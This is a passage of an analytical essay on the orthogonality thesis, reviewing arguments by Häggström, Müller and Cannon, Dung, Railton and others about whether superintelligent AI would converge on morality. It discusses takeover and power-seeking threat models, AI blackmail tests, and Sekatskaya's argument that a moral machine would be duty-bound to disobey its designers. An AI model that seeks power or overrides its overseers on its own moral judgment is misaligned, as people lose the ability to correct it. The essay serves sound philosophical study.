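The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its interest in paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal.

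This answer nearly settles the question by definition, and Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity". He assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of the theory he is defending. If moral truths moved every sufficiently intelligent agent, the assumption would be false. The comparison of paperclip numbers has the same weakness. It shows that an agent that judges everything by paperclips will keep doing so, but Müller and Cannon doubt that a general intelligence would judge everything that way. Still, Häggström coherently describes a machine that examines its final goal and keeps it, and a critic who thinks such a machine is impossible has to explain what would prevent it.

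The special situations in which a machine would change its goal involve other agents. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and can read its source code. The captor threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine obeys, the captor offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips than refusing, so the machine rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that this blackmail works on a machine that follows either of the two classical theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory. It apparently does not work on one that follows functional decision theory, whose designers wanted agents to be able to resist such threats.

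Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use such cases against what they call the strong orthogonality thesis, that in any given environment more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. The cases do not affect their weak version, that for more or less every combination of intelligence level and final goal there is some environment where the two are compatible. The cases also offer little support to moral realists, since the captured machine changes its goal for the sake of paperclips, and a captor with worse values could make it adopt a worse goal.

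Human beings remain an awkward case because they seem to revise their final goals without anyone threatening them. Häggström suggests that they do this because they are confused about what they want, so they try out different aims until one suits them, and other people can easily influence them. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer would know what it wanted. He compares its dedication to that of a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. The comparison does not entirely help his case, because many addicts wish they did not want the drug, and some seek treatment.

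Dung offers two other explanations. The first is that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This implies that people care about their children or their religion only as a means to satisfying such drives, which is hard to believe. The second is that training may fix an AI's final goals independently of its reasoning, even if nothing similar is true of people. This is more convincing because it does not depend on that account of human motivation, though it does depend on how developers train a superintelligence.

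### What the Go player can think and what it would conclude

Häggström answers the lists of thoughts by distinguishing two senses of "accessible". A claim is weakly accessible to an agent if the agent can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is true. Everything that people can consider is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, so the Go player can consider all the thoughts in the right-hand column. But greater intelligence can make a claim less strongly accessible, because it also helps an agent avoid false conclusions. For example, the claim that the moon is made of green cheese becomes less strongly accessible as an agent grows more intelligent.

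He then considers the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, he says, negative utility means fewer wins. "Other things being equal" means that the number of wins stays the same, so killing all humans has a utility of exactly zero, and the machine, being intelligent, would reject the claim as false.

Müller and Cannon used "utility" in a different sense. On LessWrong, Müller explained that in a similar item on their list they meant utility in Bentham's sense, as pleasure and the absence of pain. Häggström anticipates this and rewrites the claim to say that killing all humans would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. He says the Go player could work out that this is true and still carry on with its plan, because it cares about Go and not about pleasure.

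This reply works for claims about pleasure and pain, which anyone can accept without approving or disapproving of anything. It works less well for the claim that some things matter more than winning at Go. If moral realism is true, that claim may be true in a sense that doesn't depend on the machine's own goal, and the machine might be able to discover this. Häggström recognizes this, but adds that realism alone would not guarantee that the machine would act on what it found.

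Häggström sees no reason to treat general intelligence as a separate category. All of the paperclip maximizer's reasoning, including the reasoning that leads it to give up its goal, serves to produce more paperclips. He says he would be "hard-pressed" to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, and he proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone names one. An ability that serves a goal can also have other effects, just as someone who learns a language for business may come to love its poetry. But to show that this happens with ethics, Müller and Cannon would have to identify an ability that a machine could not have without coming to care about something new. Müller conceded on LessWrong that they had left instrumental intelligence "somewhat under-defined", though he thought that those who apply the idea to future machines should also define it in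 more detail.

### Restating the argument in terms of power

On LessWrong, Müller gave a more formal version of the argument he was criticizing. Its first premise is that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals, then there is an existential risk. The second premise is that there is such a prospect, and the conclusion is that there is an existential risk. This version is valid, and the dispute is about whether one superintelligent system could both be out of human control and be able to have any goals.

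Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest how it could. They argue that the case for catastrophic risk does not need a unified notion of general intelligence, or machines with humanlike beliefs and desires. It needs systems that are very good at tasks useful for gaining power, such as spreading misinformation, developing weapons and making money on the stock market. They propose the word "supercapability" for this. Less capable systems might also gain power if there were enough copies working together, or if people handed it to them, as an army might hand over control of its drones. The argument then becomes:

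1. People may build AI systems so capable at gaining power that nobody could stop them.
2. Being this capable is compatible with having a goal whose pursuit would destroy humanity.
3. So people may build a system that could destroy humanity in pursuit of its goal.

"Capable" means the same thing throughout, so the charge of equivocation no longer applies. The conclusion is still weaker than it looks, because "compatible" means only that the dangerous combination is possible, not that it is likely.

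Müller and Cannon can still dispute the second premise. On LessWrong, Müller wrote that merely instrumental intelligence would be "very limited", and that the generality needed for existential risk would exclude orthogonality. But this assumes that an agent that thinks broadly enough about means will also question its ends. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without questioning their ends. This is a strong reply because Müller and Cannon themselves rely on what human beings do. They could say that a superintelligence would reflect better than these people did, but then they need to show that better reflection leads to better goals.

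Following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, Häggström pictures an AI's goal as moving through a space of possible goals whenever the AI revises it. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the goal could settle almost anywhere, whereas if every superintelligence must become moral, it can settle in only one place. Between these extremes, there might be several places where it could settle, some good and some bad. Developers would then have to start the system near a good one, because reflection would change the AI's goals, as Müller and Cannon argue, but would not by itself make them safe.

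Their objection has more force as a challenge about likelihood. Müller suggested that a valid argument might appeal to a "sufficient probability" of high risk from instrumental intelligence, and the paper accepts that such AI could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that makes several claims about likelihood explicit. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, none of which mentions intelligence: by 2070 it will be feasible to build powerful AI agents; there will be strong incentives to build them; aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people; this will grow into humanity's complete disempowerment; and that disempowerment will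 be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad objects that the usual support for the premises about alignment and power-seeking is too weak. Power would help an agent achieve many goals, but it does not follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone regardless of the harm to others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A defender of the restated argument has to show that AI systems are likely to lack such concerns or have them too weakly, whereas the orthogonality thesis is only that this is possible.

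Thorstad also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused, explaining that its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering. So a model that can discuss many subjects can produce the kind of thought that AlphaGo+++ supposedly could not have. This supports Häggström's view that a capable machine can have such thoughts. But a refusal in conversation is limited evidence of how a model would act, and in Anthropic's blackmail tests such thoughts did not always prevent misconduct.

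## 2021 to 2026: Would knowing what is right make an AI do it?

As Häggström admits, his reply to Müller and Cannon would fail if a superintelligence discovered objective moral truths and gave up its paperclips for them. He thinks this would require three things:

1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

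He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. He names the conditions moral realism, moral cognitivism and moral internalism, but uses the last two terms in unusually strong senses. Cognitivism is normally the view that moral claims can be true or false, which doesn't imply that anyone can find out which ones are true. Internalists normally hold only that a moral judgment brings some motivation, which other desires may outweigh. So a philosopher could accept all three views in their usual senses and still reject the Tall Order.

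Häggström pictures an AI's goals moving through a space of possible goals. The Tall Order would bring every superintelligence to the same end point, though there could be several if the true morality sometimes leaves two acts equally good and machines break such ties differently. He adds that a goal might never settle, because the machine keeps revising it. With a moderate number of end points, each would have a "basin of attraction", a region of starting goals from which reflection leads to that end point. Anyone arguing for convergence has to show that a single basin covers the whole space.

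### Could a superintelligence miss the moral truth?

In 2023 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that a superintelligence would probably learn the moral truth and follow it. A machine able to take over the world would have to know a lot of mathematics. It would also know modal facts, about what is possible or necessary, such as that nobody can be a married bachelor. If realism is true, he argues, moral facts are similar, and a mind that could work out the others would work out these too. He regards skill at achieving goals as just one part of reasoning, and thinks we have no more reason to expect a machine with only that part than one that reasons well about everything except black holes.

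He also compares machines with people. Evolution favored whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but it gave us a general ability to reason, which we also use on questions unrelated to reproduction. Training might likewise give a machine more insight than its developers intended. This helps to answer the point that a paperclip maximizer has no use for moral truths. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that have no practical use, and a machine might learn moral truths in the same incidental way.

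But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whereas a terrible moral view may contain no contradiction. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar. If reasoning mainly makes an agent's views more consistent, agents that start from different values may end up with different consistent moralities. Bentham's Bulldog thinks reflection can also reveal new truths. It may, but he needs to explain how it would correct an agent whose starting values were consistent but wrong.

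The philosopher Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, uses the comparison with mathematics more cautiously. A correct proof is correct whether a human, an AI or an extraterrestrial finds it. If moral truths are like this, she sees "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about values. She doesn't think this is certain, because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them are still open questions.

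Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that ethical ability and general intelligence may have a "root connection", so that removing one from a machine would damage the other. This argument does not depend on moral truths resembling theorems. Infants have to predict the people around them, so they learn to model what others want and believe, and to represent situations from other points of view. By the age of three or four, children question adults' rules that they think are harmful or unfair. Railton thinks the same general learning produces both their understanding of other people and their sense of right and wrong.

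Some of his evidence comes from psychopaths, who have serious difficulty paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. He grants that "Machiavellian" people can be intelligent and successful, but argues that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is easier than building one.

Railton also polled students in his ethics lectures about runaway trolleys. Between 60% and 70% said one should not beckon a man onto the track so that his body stops a trolley from hitting five workers. But 70% to 90% approved of waving the five workers off the track, even though another worker would follow the gesture into the trolley's path. Most also said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning the man, but not for waving to the workers. Railton infers that people judge an act partly by asking what kind of person would do it, which draws on their ordinary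 ability to predict others. He treats the polls as only suggestive.

If he is right, a machine that predicts people well has much of what it needs to make moral judgments. It could also use this ability to seem trustworthy. The evidence about psychopaths comes from humans, whose abilities develop together, and a machine might learn to understand people in another way. Many copies of one machine with the same goal could form a community that shares knowledge without caring about anyone outside it.

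### From moral skill to moral motivation

Dung replies that such arguments confuse moral skill with moral motivation. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with a superintelligence being better than anyone at working out what it ought to do and at writing ethics papers. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to act on its conclusions. It usually has no motive to adopt a moral goal either, since that would mean fewer paperclips.

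This is a good answer to anyone who infers good conduct from moral expertise. It is a less complete answer to Railton, who defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as a capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond appropriately to them. If a machine had to give weight to people's interests to learn some of its other abilities, its goals and its intelligence would not be independent. But Railton's evidence is too limited to show that machines must do this.

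In a short summary of his article, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's example that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This might suggest that intelligence improves people's morals. However, many of the scientists who left, including Albert Einstein, were Jews whom the regime persecuted, so they did not need unusual insight to oppose it. Those who did have more insight than their neighbors presumably already cared about other people, which a paperclip maximizer does not.

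Bentham's Bulldog thinks that reason can supply the missing motive. He argues that a fully rational person would care about pain on future Tuesdays, whatever desires he began with, and that a fully rational machine would likewise see that happiness is worth more than paperclips and pursue it. But this uses "rational" in the richer sense that Bostrom sets aside. In that sense, a fully rational machine has good goals by definition, and the dispute is about whether a highly intelligent machine must be rational in this way. Even a machine that came to value its own pleasure might not value anyone else's. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would see that the distinction between itself and others is arbitrary, though he accepts that this is controversial.

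A later essay, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, offers two accounts of how moral beliefs might affect goals. On the stronger account, an ideally rational agent that judges something wrong has a decisive reason not to make it a final goal. On the weaker one, a sufficiently rational agent has some motivation to avoid what it judges wrong, though other motives could outweigh it. The essay relies on the weaker account and concludes only that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. It concedes that this argument does not rule out a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Since Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible in principle, the argument does not establish the title's claim.

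### Credences and a wager

Bentham's Bulldog is less confident than his arguments might suggest. He gives moral realism about an 85% chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis about 50%, and he thinks there is about an 8% chance that AI will end humanity. He then adds a wager. If realism is false, he argues, nothing matters, so we lose nothing by acting as if it is true. He gives this reasoning a 50% chance of being right. The chance that realism is false and the wager also fails is then

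0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075,

from which he concludes that there is a 92.5% chance that realism is true.

That last step is a mistake. The 92.5% is the chance that either realism is true or we should act as if it were. A hiker with no other way home may have good reason to act as if a bridge will hold, but this does not make the bridge stronger. Likewise, a machine can discover moral truths only if they exist, whether or not it is wise for us to bet on them. The figure should therefore stay at 85% for the argument about orthogonality. Many people who reject realism would also reject the wager, because they do not agree that nothing would matter if realism were false.

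### What internalism rules out

Motivational internalism, the view that whoever judges an act right is motivated to do it, seems to give the realist a quicker argument. If internalism is true and a superintelligence would judge correctly what is right, then it would be motivated to do what is right. Whether this argument works depends on the kind of internalism. Dung distinguishes a strong version from a conditional one, and Arbital uses "universalist moral internalism" for a further position that had no standard name.

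| View | Claim | A machine that discusses ethics expertly and kills people without hesitation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong internalism | Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. | It does not sincerely judge that killing is wrong. |
| Conditional internalism | This holds only for those who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. | It may judge sincerely but fail to meet the condition. |
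| Universalist internalism | What is right motivates anyone who understands it. | It cannot understand that killing is wrong and be wholly unmoved. |

Dung assumes strong internalism for the sake of argument and considers the amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists do not usually deny that such a person could exist, but they do deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgments, perhaps because by "wrong" the professor means only what other people call wrong. They can likewise conclude that a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, a conclusion Dung calls "not comforting".

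A few symbols show where the realist's argument fails. Let U mean that an agent can give correct and well-argued answers to moral questions, J that it sincerely judges an act right, and M that it has some motivation to do it. The argument then needs three steps:

high intelligence → U → J → M.

Strong internalism supplies only the last of these steps, from J to M. Even if great intelligence brings U, the realist still has to get from U to J, and internalists themselves explain the amoralist by saying that someone can have U without J.

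Universalist internalism would close this gap if "understands" meant U, because anyone with U would then have M. It is therefore the version that threatens the orthogonality thesis, but also the hardest to defend. According to Arbital, modern internalists more often hold that a person who calls something right is partly claiming that it motivates them. This view doesn't imply anything about what motivates a machine.

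Even universalist internalism guarantees only some motivation, which a stronger desire for paperclips could override. To rule this out, a realist needs Häggström's stronger claim that moral knowledge compels action. Sekatskaya is sympathetic to the idea that a machine could discover moral truths, but she argues that recognizing an obligation is very different from being unable to break it, and that we can praise or blame agents only because they can do wrong. If she is right, a realist who hopes that machines will become free moral agents should not also expect moral knowledge to compel them.

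### Whether the machine really understands

A realist may reply that a machine unmoved by moral truth doesn't really understand it, and so isn't fully intelligent. Arbital responds that the machine might still be able to build Dyson spheres (vast structures that collect a star's energy) and predict with extreme accuracy what people will say about ethics.

The realist's point would matter more if the missing understanding made the machine worse at something else, such as engineering or deception. Railton's suggestion gives some reason to think it would. Moral understanding might also require consciousness. A machine that had never felt pain might know everything about nerves and behavior without grasping why pain is bad, just as someone blind from birth can learn the physics of color without knowing what red looks like. Bentham's Bulldog answers that a machine clever enough to destroy the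 world might have to be conscious, and that if it weren't, it might work out the value of experience anyway or try to become conscious to find out. These are guesses, and if they are wrong, the machine could lack moral understanding and still be just as good at building factories.

### What the survey figures show

Dung notes that both premises of the internalist argument are fairly popular. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism. For internalism the figure was 41.18%, and for externalism 44.80%. Multiplying the figures for realism and internalism gives

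0.6535 × 0.4118 ≈ 0.27.

The result is neither the share of metaethicists who hold both views nor the probability that both are true.

The share who hold both realism and internalism would be about 27% only if the two opinions were independent. If the same people answered both questions, the figures are compatible with any overlap from about 6.5% to 41%. The share is probably below 27%, because realists tend to be externalists. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, which covers 931 philosophers who took the 2009 survey, gives a correlation of 0.194 between realism and externalism. If realism were negatively correlated with internalism to the same degree among the metaethicists of 2020, about 22% would hold both views. This is a rough estimate, since the 2009 correlation comes from philosophers in every field.

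The percentages are also not probabilities. If eight of twelve jurors think a defendant is guilty, the chance of guilt is not necessarily two thirds. The strength of their vote as evidence depends on how reliable they are and whether they decided independently. Even if the percentages were probabilities, we would have to multiply the probability of realism by the probability of internalism given realism to get the probability that both are true.

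The Tall Order also requires more than these two views. Many internalists accept only a conditional version of internalism, and the survey had no question about whether people, let alone machines, can know moral truths. Dung says that skepticism about moral knowledge plays only a minor role in current debates, but few philosophers who think people have some moral knowledge are committed to saying every superintelligence would acquire it.

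### Would a moral superintelligence be safe?

If the Tall Order holds and every superintelligence becomes moral, people would be safe only if morality favors their survival. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for the claim that human extinction would be ethically best, for example in an evolutionary framework, and that a superintelligence might accept them. They do not advocate this view, but they point out that extinction might not involve harming anyone. They also say that those who warn about AI do not take the position that extinction would be ethically best but regrettable to them as human beings.

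Häggström answers that Bostrom comes very close to this position in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom considers what would happen if hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, were objectively true. A superintelligence that acted on it would turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the machine would kill everyone, much as a paperclip maximizer would.

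If utilitarianism were true but knowing this did not make machines act on it, people could choose a superintelligence's values when they designed it. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which hedonium fills all of the accessible universe except a preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish. Since about a hundred billion galaxies would be left for hedonium, the preserve would reduce the possible pleasure by only about one part in 10¹¹. A strict utilitarian machine would presumably refuse even this, unless the preserve produced as much pleasure as hedonium would, so in this case humanity would be better off if the convergence argument failed.

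Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if killing us were objectively good, it ought to happen, and Dung says we probably ought not to resist. Many realists would reply that people have rights that forbid killing them, and if they are correct, a machine that discovered the moral truth would leave us alone. But someone can be confident that moral truths exist without knowing whether they include such rights.

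Even a machine that respected human life might refuse to do what people told it. Sekatskaya argues that a genuine moral agent would follow objective values whatever its designers wanted, and would have a duty to disobey its designers if their values were mistaken. She expects a conflict over the machine's own status, because it would reject any list of values that treated it as a mere tool. Her confidence that the machine would do what is right is hard to reconcile with her view that free agents can break moral rules. A machine that wrongly believed it had found the moral truth might disobey just as firmly, so designers would need a way to tell whether a disobedient machine had actually found it.

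Häggström concludes that the possibility of convergence lowers the risk from AI but does not remove it. If p is the probability that the Tall Order holds, and R₁ and R₀ are the risks of human extinction with and without it, then

total risk = p × R₁ + (1 − p) × R₀.

Someone might give the Tall Order a one in five chance and think a moral superintelligence would be harmless, so that R₁ is zero. The total would then be four fifths of R₀. But if the true morality required a superintelligence to replace us with hedonium, R₁ could be higher than R₀, and convergence would make human extinction more likely.
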